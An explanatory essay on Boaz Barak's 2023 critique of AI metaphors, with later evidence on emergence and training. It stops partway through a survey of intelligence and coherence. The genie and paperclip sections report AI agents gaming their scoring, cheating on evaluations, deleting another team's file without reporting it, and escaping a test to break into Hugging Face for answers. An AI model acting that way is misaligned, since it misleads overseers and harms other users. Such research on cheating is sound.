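# Boaz Barak's essay "Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them" (2023)

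## What does the essay argue?

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, posted *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* on 28 June 2023 on the blog Windows on Theory and on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. He goes through eight comparisons people then used for AI, including a parrot, a genie and a shapeless monster, and finds something wrong with nearly all of them. He concludes that present AI systems are "fundamentally new objects" and that no single metaphor captures them. He uses the word "metaphor" loosely, to include analogies and thought experiments.

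Barak first became known for his work in cryptography and computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Barak's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a doctorate from the Weizmann Institute in 2004, posts at Princeton and Microsoft Research, and then a Harvard professorship, with papers on neural networks from 2019 on. He started work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in January 2024, according to the CV. He had spoken at an OpenAI workshop on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) in February 2023, but he wrote the essay as an academic, about half a year before joining the company. A reader who first meets him as a member of OpenAI's alignment team could easily mistake it for a defence of his employer's product. He has kept the Harvard post, and Barak's blog (2026) has notes from the AI safety course he is teaching there this autumn.

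The essay did not attract much attention. In March 2026, Barak's LessWrong page showed 44 points (readers' votes) and 18 comments for it. An earlier post listed there, on why AI will not take over the world, had 134 points and 97 comments.

### Language models in mid-2023

Several of the eight comparisons are about language models, and they are hard to judge without knowing roughly how such a model works. A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles as tokens (words or parts of words). Given the tokens so far, it predicts the next one, and it writes a passage by repeating this step.

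Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next word in a very large amount of text from the web, books and code, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve those predictions. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at five to fifty trillion tokens or more. Pretraining grew so large partly because nobody has to write the training examples. Any existing text becomes training data once the next word is hidden, as Chen explains in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 2 Modern LLM Training*, notes on one of Barak's lectures.

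Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, which is less useful than it sounds. Lambert gives the example of a sentence that breaks off just before the name of the American president in 2006. A pretrained model completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

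In part of that further training, the model is shown good answers to copy. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For the first chatbots, the scores were based on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and the chatbot was trained against those predictions. Engineers added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because predicted preferences only approximate what people want, and a chatbot trained too hard to maximise them gets worse at giving people what they want. Scoring answers by direct checks, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, became central to training only after Barak wrote the essay.

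OpenAI had released ChatGPT seven months before the essay, and by February 2023 it had 100 million users. Most of them had never used anything like it, and writers hurried to explain it through comparisons. "It seems that every week someone mints a fresh metaphor for AI," Barak complained, and three of the eight metaphors he lists come from magazine articles published in February, May and June 2023. Policymakers also used comparisons. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a "dazzling range" of analogies in debates over how the law should respond to AI.

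### From "computer" to a rule for metaphors

Barak opens with the history of the word "computer". Since the 1700s it had meant a person who calculated for a living, and by the late nineteenth century that person was often a woman. The electronic device was named after the job it would replace, though the replacement was slow, and NASA still needed human computers into the 1960s. Anyone reasoning from the name in 1950 would have predicted the first use of the machines but missed nearly everything that followed. Scientific calculation is now a small part of what computers do, and the loss of those jobs was a tiny fraction of the machines' effect on work.

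It is a good example, partly because it does not all point one way. Alan Turing arrived at the Turing machine, the abstract model underneath the whole theory of computing, by describing a human computer writing symbols on squared paper. The comparison that hid the future of the device was also the one that founded the science of it. Barak cites both facts and seems comfortable with both. (The opening is also itself an analogy, from the history of computers to the prospects of AI.)

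He then names two kinds of article he distrusts. The first has the form "AI is nothing new because it is just like X". He thinks AI based on deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, is new. The second has the form "AI is going to certainly cause Y because it is just like X". He thinks nobody understands AI well enough to predict its effects with confidence. He worries most about articles for the general public, whose readers cannot easily tell where a comparison fails.

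Barak still considers metaphors valuable "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for stories built to bring out an intuition, and says he uses them in teaching and research. But he gives an example of how a metaphor he believes in misled him. In an earlier post, he had argued that human learning is a better model for deep learning than statistics is. People learn easy things before hard ones, so if the comparison held, one would expect large gains from presenting training text in a sensible order, a practice called curriculum learning. Barak had "yet to see a convincing demonstration of this", though filtering the text for quality did seem to help.

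Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues have since run the experiment properly in *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), and their results support him fairly well. They trained more than 200 models of up to three billion parameters on text sorted from easy to hard by measures such as readability and variety of vocabulary. The better combinations of measure and schedule matched the accuracy of randomly ordered training in 18 to 45 percent fewer steps. With a strict order throughout, that lead had mostly shrunk by the end. Using the easy-to-hard order only as a warm-up, before switching to random order, produced lasting gains of up to 3.5 percent.

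Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, ran training for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. One of their orderings, modelled closely on human learning, sorts text by the age at which people learn the words. It gave no consistent advantage on tests of grammar. The text it placed early also tended to contain computer code and structured data, which children don't start with. All three of their orderings made training steadier in the smallest models, but the benefit had mostly faded by 410 million parameters. GPT-3, the 2020 model that Barak uses for his figures, has 175 billion.

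Developers do now order their training data, but mainly by quality. Elgaar and Amiri point to OLMo 2, an openly documented model whose training ends with a shorter stage that has a larger share of high-quality sources. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that, in tests on models of 610 million parameters, good data helped most when placed at the point in training that the finished model retained best. This finding concerns the mechanics of training, and comparing models to schoolchildren would not have led anyone to it. "No convincing demonstration" is now too strong a claim for small models, but "extremely useful", as the metaphor implied, still looks wrong.

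The body of the essay is a tour of the eight comparisons:

- **Stochastic parrot:** a language model strings together bits of text by probability, without reference to meaning.
- **JPEG of the web:** ChatGPT is a blurry, compressed copy of the text on the internet.
- **The new McKinsey:** AI is like a management consultancy that companies hire to cut costs.
- **Markets, bureaucracies and democracies:** AI is one more large system for processing a society's information.
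- **King Midas or the genie:** AI grants the literal wish and spoils its purpose.
- **Paperclip maximizer:** an AI pursues one goal so completely that it leaves no resources for people.
- **Alien or new species:** AI is the next and larger-brained arrival, and will stand to humans as humans do to chimpanzees.
- **Shoggoth:** AI is a creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that nobody understands.

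Barak ends by arguing that people should at most say "This aspect of AI is like X", or that certain types of AI system, used in a certain way, are like X. This rule is modest and easy to apply. For example, a reader can check the claim that a chatbot is like a parrot *in being trained to imitate*.

### Poor descriptions and unlikely scenarios

The title promises reasons for disliking metaphors, and the reasons turn out to be of two sorts that Barak never separates.

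One of Barak's complaints is that some metaphors describe AI badly. He argues that comparing AI to a parrot, a JPEG, McKinsey or markets captures something true but misses things that matter more. He considers the shoggoth metaphor so vague that everyone can read their existing opinion into it.

Barak calls the paperclip maximizer "a metaphor I quite like" and says that it gives good intuition for the scenario it models. He considers that scenario unlikely because he expects highly intelligent systems to avoid pursuing any one goal to the extreme. This is a disagreement about what will happen, and it doesn't affect how well the metaphor describes the scenario. Similarly, he grants the genie metaphor's point that people can rarely specify exactly what they want, and disputes only how hard the resulting problem will be to solve. He objects to the new species metaphor both as a description,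 because it fits few AI systems, and as a forecast, because he doesn't think AI will soon surpass humans at everything.

The difference matters because the two claims need different evidence. We can test existing language models to see whether they are parrots. Whether a future system would strip the planet for paperclips depends on how such systems will be built and on what strong optimization does. The essay's closing rule doesn't help there, because someone could follow it and write that *one possible type* of AI would behave like a paperclip maximizer, and Barak would still disagree.

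In the comments under the LessWrong version of the essay, one reader praised its method of asking where each analogy is apt. But much of the argument was about the paperclip scenario, and it mostly concerned how AI would behave rather than metaphor. One commenter objected that a program can be dangerous without being fanatical, just as a rocket strapped to a car can, since the rocket runs until its fuel is gone. Barak answered that an optimizer without constraints would be of little use to anyone, like a gun without a safety.

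Barak distrusts confident predictions about AI because people do not understand it well enough to make them. That should make him as wary of confident reassurance as of confident alarm. He mostly hedges ("I find it unlikely", "I suspect"), but he writes of the paperclip scenario that "AIs will be smarter than that". This unhedged prediction about systems that nobody had built is in some tension with his starting point.

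### Does it follow that AI is new?

The essay's largest claim is that AI is fundamentally new. A reader could easily think the eight metaphors had established this, reasoning that because each comparison leaves something out, AI must be unlike anything before it.

The failure of eight metaphors to fit AI doesn't show that AI is fundamentally new, so that claim needs separate support. Every comparison between different things leaves something out. A tram is something like a bus and something like a train, and neither word covers it, but nobody thinks trams are a fundamentally new kind of object. AI could also be a mixture of several of the eight things, or very like a ninth that no one has proposed.

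In a parenthesis, Barak admits that the idea of stacking more layers in a neural network goes back to Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s, but replies that in science, time and again, "more is different". The phrase is the title of a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denies that one can therefore work out how large things behave from the laws of small ones. He writes that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear."

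His simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogens at the base, and quantum mechanics lets it flip inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody has observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, never flips, and a sugar made by a living thing keeps its left- or right-handed form permanently. The same laws apply to every molecule in the series, but by the end the chemist has to think about handedness instead of flipping, even though handedness had no stable meaning for ammonia.

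Anderson's argument is a good answer to people who dismiss a large AI model as only a next-token predictor, or only Rosenblatt's old network with more layers. They assume that the larger system can do nothing fundamentally new, when it may do things that nobody could have predicted from the small one. Barak thinks this has happened, and cites the abilities that appeared in GPT-3 as it grew.

Anderson's "more is different" gives much less support to the claim that AI resembles nothing else. The properties he describes are new relative to the parts. A crystal has a rigidity that its atoms lack, but many other crystals are rigid too. Markets and bureaucracies are also large aggregates that behave unlike the people in them, so someone who compares AI to them could quote "more is different" as justifiably as Barak does. Anderson also warns that there may be "no useful parallel" between the way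 complexity arises in simple physical systems and the way it arises in biological and cultural ones. For the physics, he had a theory of why the change happens, called broken symmetry. Barak uses the slogan without such a theory, so it is another metaphor for AI and subject to his own rule about metaphors.

Barak's discussion of markets contains a better argument that AI is new. He notes that people were using one program as a tutor, a researcher, a writing assistant and a coding assistant, and it is hard to name an earlier machine with that range of uses. If he had built on this, he would have had a claim about a particular property, which is easier to defend or attack than the claim that AI is "fundamentally new".

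The closing rule does not depend on the essay's claim that AI is new. It would be sound advice even if AI were thoroughly familiar, because it requires only that comparisons be partial, and they always are. But it gives no way to tell which comparisons get the important part right.

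## How well do popular comparisons describe language models?

Five of Barak's eight comparisons are about systems that people were already using in 2023, so experiments and the events of the three years since then can provide evidence for or against them.

### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the parrot comparison in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of ever-larger language models. They described such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Barak notes that several of their criticisms don't depend on the parrot, but it was the parrot that caught on. Bender (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u".

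Barak accepts that the phrase is literally true of pretraining. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions.

Barak objects that this number misses what matters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Barak puts the loss at 1.97 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 1.73 for the full 175-billion-parameter version. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 14% (e^-1.97) and 17.7% (e^-1.73) for the correct next token. By that measure, the full model is only a slightly better parrot. Yet it scores 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, while the smaller one scores 9.2%. Barak considers such "emerging capabilities" the essential property of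 language models, and thinks the parrot metaphor obscures them.

The sums are right, though they rest on a trend line fitted to OpenAI's models, not on direct measurements of these two. But they make the gap in prediction look smaller than it is. A difference of 0.24 per token adds up to 24 over a 100-token passage, so the full model would typically give the real passage a probability e^24, or about 26 billion, times higher than the smaller model would.

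The smaller model was also more capable than Barak implies when he writes that on many tasks it "barely beats random guessing". It scored 9.2% on three-digit subtraction, about ninety times better than random guessing, which would be right about once in a thousand tries at best.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed many of these jumps in ability to the way researchers scored the models.

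OpenAI counted a subtraction as correct only if the whole answer was exact. Suppose the answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right 45% of the time. It gets all three right 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 9% of the time. If it gets each digit right 98% of the time, the score is 94%. Roughly doubling the accuracy per digit therefore raises the score tenfold. This is only an illustration, because borrowing links the digits in real subtraction. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent leaps in the GPT-3 family became smooth, predictable curves when answers got partial credit. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks just by choosing a harsh enough measure.

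Another objection to Barak's example is that it compares only two models, one thirteen times the size of the other. With no models of intermediate size, even steady improvement would look like a sudden jump.

He took up the dispute that December, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. He accepts that many abrupt curves are of this kind, and points out that he and his colleagues had found gradual progress inside a network whose error rate fell abruptly. But he denies that all emergence is a mirage, because many real tasks consist of steps that must all succeed. If a task has a hundred steps, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time finishes it 37% of the time, and at 99.9% per step it finishes 90% of the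 time. Often nobody knows in advance how to break a task into steps, so one could forecast a model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

That claim is more careful than the essay's. It is only that people can't foresee the results, which allows for smooth underlying progress. Wei was not persuaded by the mirage argument either. In his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he stresses that nobody explicitly trains models to have these abilities and nobody has tested for all of them.

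Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real, though not quite in the way Barak assumed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on additions longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could do the longer additions and those that could not. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created it. But the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, so someone who trains only one model at each size, which is all that most budgets allow, may see a sudden jump.

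Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes to find when a model could first continue a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs. Larger models gained it earlier on average, and a few of the smaller ones never did. It coincided with new attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on when it predicts the next one. When the researchers transplanted those patterns into a copy of the model saved shortly before the ability emerged, the copy gained most of the ability. Their largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the mechanism in GPT-3 may be more complicated.

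All this research concerns how abilities appear, and a system that only repeats text could presumably also improve suddenly. The GPT-3 paper has better evidence on whether the model is repeating what it has seen than the jump that Barak quotes. OpenAI searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems it had used, and found 17 of the addition problems and two of the subtraction problems. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in doing the sum, not in remembering it.

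Subtraction is still an awkward example to choose. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-32B scored above 99% on addition but about 56% on subtraction, and that Qwen3-8B had similar scores. The researchers gave these models no worked examples, whereas GPT-3 had some. Even so, a person who could add almost perfectly would not get nearly half of their subtractions wrong. The models have learned something more general than a list of answers, but their ability is less even than a schoolchild's.

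### Parrots and proofs

Bender, a linguist, still holds the central claim behind the parrot comparison. In her 2026 article she writes that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form", as ELIZA did in 1966. ELIZA was a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and its users confided in it. Bender argues that people understand language by working out what its author must have meant, and that when they do the same with a machine's text, they imagine a mind that isn't there. She calls the result a "parlor trick", and thinks people who claim that chatbots reason are extrapolating from performance on limited sets of test questions.

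This year's mathematics is hard to explain that way. By August, Collas (2026) had written in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that language models were refuting long-standing conjectures and solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Gil Kalai (November 2026) explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* that the conjecture is now settled. The model could not have copied the proof, because none existed before. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified the proof, so its validity does not depend on a reader imagining a mind behind the text.

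On the same day, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers had expected 2, according to Andreas Maier (November 2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, so a system that echoed the opinions in its training text would have leaned towards 2.

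Bender could consistently reply that a formal proof is itself a manipulation of symbols, and that Lean understands no more than ELIZA did. But the word "only" would then mean very little, since manipulating symbols would be enough to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to settle. Collas has a different reservation: he regards theorems and proofs as by-products of mathematics, whose real product is human understanding. His view concerns the purpose of mathematics and doesn't support the claim that the machines are parrots.

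A better defence is that Bender, Gebru and colleagues were describing the models of 2021, which learned almost entirely by predicting text. Barak cites AlphaGo, the Go program that began by predicting human moves and became better than any human by playing against itself. The example helps his argument less than he thinks, because it shows that a system that starts as an imitator can become something else through a different kind of training. Language models have since done the same through reinforcement learning.

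In the blog critique *polly wants a better argument*, segyges mentions the narrow reading as the most charitable one, but objects that people have always used the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a general dismissal, and thinks it is false even for models trained only on text. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* attributes the disagreement to the lack of a clear definition, which leaves the claim refuted on some readings and valid on others. The parrot comparison still describes pretraining accurately, but it was badly wrong as a guide to what the finished systems would be able to do, and Barak was right to say so in 2023.

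### A blurry JPEG and a management consultancy

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made two of the comparisons, both in the *New Yorker*. In February 2023 he called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web". JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail, and Chiang asked "how much use is a blurry jpeg, when you still have the original?"

Barak replied that ChatGPT's 100 million users had clearly found a use for it. This does answer Chiang's question. It says nothing about whether ChatGPT is a compressed copy, though, because a compressed copy can be very popular. (Most photographs online are JPEGs.)

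Barak grants that Chiang's JPEG comparison has some truth in it, because 175 billion parameters take up little space compared with the internet. The gap is much smaller between the parameters and the text the model learned from. Stored at 16 bits each, the parameters take up 350 gigabytes, while the filtered web text that made up most of GPT-3's training data took up 570. A more serious problem, which also applies to the parrot comparison, is that a blurred copy of the web can return only a blurred version of what was there, and nearly all of those subtraction problems were not on the web. The JPEG comparison works reasonably well when a model reproduces a fact or quotation imperfectly, but poorly when it works something out.

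In May 2023, Chiang compared AI to a consultancy "along the lines of McKinsey & Company". Barak's main reply was about scale. He put the major consulting companies' combined revenue at less than $30 billion a year. If AI had no more impact than that, he wrote, it would count as an "AI Fizzle", the name he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had given to a future in which AI disappoints.

Barak doesn't say which firms he counted. His figure is plausible for McKinsey and its closest rivals, but much too low if it includes the consulting arms of the big accountancy firms. Still, he was right on his own terms. *Fortune* (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI reportedly took in another $10 billion, according to The Next Web (November 2026) in *OpenAI revenue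 hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Together, the two companies took in nearly as much in three months as Barak estimated the consultancies did in a year. Both made operating losses, but Barak was comparing size, and AI is already well past a fizzle by that measure.

Chiang, though, was writing about whom AI would serve, not really about size, and a very large McKinsey would have worried him more than a small one. Barak's other reply comes closer to addressing this concern. He says that the exciting uses of AI, like those of the computer, create new possibilities rather than just cutting costs. The mathematics of 2026 is a good example, but it doesn't show what most customers are paying for, and a company can use the same model to explore new ideas and to reduce its payroll.

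Chiang and Barak also disagree about the American economy. Chiang thought that many people would give up online shopping and streaming to own a home, send their children to college without lifelong debt, and go to hospital without going bankrupt. Barak answers that home ownership has stayed between 63 and 67 percent for fifty years, while college completion and life expectancy have risen. Those figures don't rebut the complaint about debt, because more people can finish college and also owe more money afterwards. Barak is more convincing when he says that the distribution of AI's benefits will depend mostly on economic policy, which varies by country.

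### Markets, bureaucracies and democracies

In the *Economist* in June 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi made the most ambitious of the five comparisons. They treat markets, bureaucracies and democracies as systems for processing information. A market takes in more facts about what people want and can supply than anyone could survey, and reduces them to prices. A bureaucracy or a democracy takes in records, votes and protests and produces decisions. On this view, a language model is another such system, taking in a vast amount of writing and producing text. Shalizi had argued in 2010 that the "singularity", the moment when technology outruns human control, had already happened in the industrial revolution.

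Barak finds Farrell's comparison interesting and objects mainly to his remark that language models are "nothing new". The individual uses Barak lists, such as tutoring and coding, don't look like turning a society's data into a decision for everyone.

The objection works against the 1:1 version of the comparison, which Barak admits that Farrell and Shalizi don't hold. It is weaker against *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which they published in *Science* in 2025 with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that large models are best seen as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A private tutor and a library both fit that description easily. The four also call the technology a new kind, so "nothing new" hardly describes their view.

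The newer version is surprisingly worse than the older one at explaining the proofs of 2026, since there was no existing disproof of the Hirsch conjecture for a model to pass on. In the older version, such a proof is like a market price, which no participant knew beforehand and which emerges from processing what they did know. But markets don't produce arguments that a reader can follow line by line, so Barak's complaint that the comparison leaves out too much seems fair here.

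### The shoggoth

Farrell and Shalizi also call markets and democracies "shoggoths". A reader of *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, remarked that Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) described a similar monster. The original shoggoths, in H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, are huge, shapeless creatures that an ancient race bred as slaves. They learned to imitate their masters and then rebelled.

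The cartoon that made shoggoths popular in AI circles shows one holding up a small smiley-face mask. The monster represents the pretrained model, and the mask represents the training from human preferences that makes a chatbot polite. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023), most researchers agree that this training improves behaviour, but the joke reflects the view of some that it leaves the underlying model as strange and inscrutable as before.

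In *Janus' Simulators*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains a related idea from a writer called Janus, that a pretrained model is a simulator. It has no aims of its own and continues a text in the voice of whatever character the text implies. ChatGPT is one such character. Alexander thinks it says it is a language model because trainers rewarded that answer, which happens to be true, and that it would say it was Darth Vader if they had rewarded that instead. Colin Fraser put it more bluntly: "Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

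Barak complains that the shoggoth metaphor is vague, joking that it is perfect because nobody knows what a shoggoth is. A commenter on LessWrong replied that he had missed the point. In the commenter's view, the shoggoth stands for something alien, hard to understand and possibly dangerous, and the mask stands for training that makes it look like a helpful human colleague without changing what it is.

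That is a definite claim, and Barak's joke doesn't address it. But other people use the image to make different claims. For Alexander, as Barak reads him, the shoggoth is monstrous because it has no personality. Fraser describes it as having strange and opaque motivations, if they can be called motivations. In another discussion on the forum, a commenter complained that speakers moved from "language models think differently from humans" to "language models are psychopathic" without noticing. The first claim is hard to deny, but the second needs evidence that a drawing can't provide.

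The mask is the part that has aged worst. Further training usually changes the same parameters that pretraining set, whereas a mask leaves what it covers intact. In 2023 one could argue that this training changed little besides manners, but developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models much better at mathematics and programming. A model's polite character could still be a poor guide to how it will act in an unusual situation, so one has to test its behaviour there.

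## How well do genies, paperclip maximizers and new species describe the danger?

The genie, the paperclip maximizer and the new species describe AI systems that nobody had built in 2023, so Barak's objections to these metaphors are mostly forecasts.

### The genie and King Midas

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. People can rarely state exactly what they want, except in games such as chess and Go, so they train a system on a stand-in. Over-optimization happens when training optimizes the system for the stand-in so heavily that the real goal suffers.

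Barak regards over-optimization as a familiar engineering problem. A model learns from one set of examples, but its developers care how it will do on others. As training continues, the error on the training examples keeps falling, but the error on new examples may start to rise because the model is memorising quirks. One remedy is early stopping, in which developers set some examples aside, test the model on them during training, and stop when the error on them stops falling. Another is regularization, which typically adds a penalty for complexity, so that training minimises (training error) + λ × (complexity). The developer chooses λ, which is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting the model doesn't learn for itself. Barak writes that protection against over-optimization often comes down to "tuning a single hyperparameter". The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting model works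 the same way.

Both remedies need a second measure that the developers trust more than the first, so that they can tell when to stop or how large to make λ. For ordinary overfitting, they can use examples they set aside, because these resemble the ones the model will meet later. But if the measure itself is wrong, as when a set of automatic tests accepts broken code, setting aside more tests of the same kind won't help. A model that has learned to pass the first tests with broken code will pass the others the same way.

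A commenter on LessWrong objected more broadly that no well-understood family of solutions exists for systems at least as capable as people. Existing plans tend to make a system less competitive, so companies might not use them even if they worked. The commenter didn't think the problem was impossible, and added that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, predicts only that nobody will solve it in time. So when Barak doubts that over-optimization is an "unsurmountable obstacle", he is denying a claim his opponents don't make.

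Developers now train models heavily on tasks that a program can score, and the genie problem has returned as reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the scoring. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security startup Gray Swan, lists how often agents built on 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store, which deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Cheating rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

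The low rates partly support Barak, because they suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But they don't suggest that a single hyperparameter was enough, and a model that behaves well in 25 scenarios may not do so elsewhere. In July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). By 2026 Barak himself regarded reward hacking as unsolved.

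The genie metaphor is also slightly wrong about these agents, because a genie obeys the words of the wish, while these agents can break explicit instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0% when the instructions didn't mention cheating. It fell to 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models the added warnings made cheating more common. The training process is more like the genie, because it rewards whatever passes the check, and a user can't change what it rewarded by wording a request more carefully.

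Catching cheating afterwards does not reliably stop it either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

### The paperclip maximizer

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), the machine-learning researcher whose "hot mess" hypothesis Barak cites, describes a paperclip company's owner who tells an AI to maximise production. The AI overthrows governments and paves the Earth with paperclip factories. This version is another genie story. Barak means a different one, in which the AI's goal has nothing to do with what its makers wanted.

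One reason he gave in the comments for doubting it is that the future is chaotic, so even a superintelligence would predict it poorly. He argued that anyone who may be wrong about the future should avoid using up a resource that might be needed later. People have learned to diversify their investments, and he suspects that AIs would learn the same lesson. He compares turning humanity's atoms into paperclips to burning all the fossil fuel in the Earth for energy.

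Uncertainty about the future gives an AI good reason to be cautious about how it pursues its goals, but no reason to care about people. An investor who diversifies still wants more money. An uncertain AI might stockpile energy and materials as insurance, which could be just as bad for the people who needed them.

Another commenter distinguished a system that contains wisdom from one that is wise. A powerful optimizer would probably have some part that understands precaution, because that is useful for almost any goal, but the system as a whole could still ignore it. The cheating tests offer a little evidence on this point. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its capability evaluations, as it reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of 475 runs each, according to The Next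 Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reported that AISI's researchers found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and suspected the training techniques instead. Barak wrote that "AIs will be smarter than that", but in these tests being smarter did not by itself make models more restrained.

The commenter who compared an optimizer to a rocket with no off switch also objected to the words "fanatical" and "monomaniacal". Barak criticizes the new species metaphor for making AI seem too much like a person, and the commenter thought he was making the same mistake by describing a program that simply runs its code as a zealot. Barak doubted that anyone would find such a program useful, but companies sometimes release products with serious flaws. SpaceXAI, for example, released Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's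 runs.

Barak's remaining reason is that intelligent entities tend to have many competing goals. One commenter also expected AIs to have many goals, but didn't find this reassuring. An agent can weigh its goals against one another and act on the total, as a household does with its budget, so the whole collection can be described as a single complicated goal. Unless something in that collection closely resembles what humans want, the commenter argued, people are no safer than they would be with a paperclip maximizer. Barak replied that he objects to the idea of pursuing goals to the extreme, whether they are simple or complicated.

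In a concession missing from the essay, he also wrote that a "hot mess" superintelligence "could still result in an existential risk for humans", though probably only if humans were a real threat to it, just as people don't spend their energy hunting down every ant. But people do destroy many ants' nests by building roads and houses, without any conflict with the ants.

### Are smarter systems less coherent?

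Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He tested it in 2023 with the help of 14 acquaintances, all of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. Four of them listed machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, famous people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single consistent set of goals. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis.

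The smarter one group ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This was true for living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. He called the survey a pilot and listed several weaknesses. His raters agreed well about intelligence but poorly about coherence. They may also have mistaken behaviour they didn't understand for incoherence. For example, a crow might be as consistent as a sea anemone but harder to follow.

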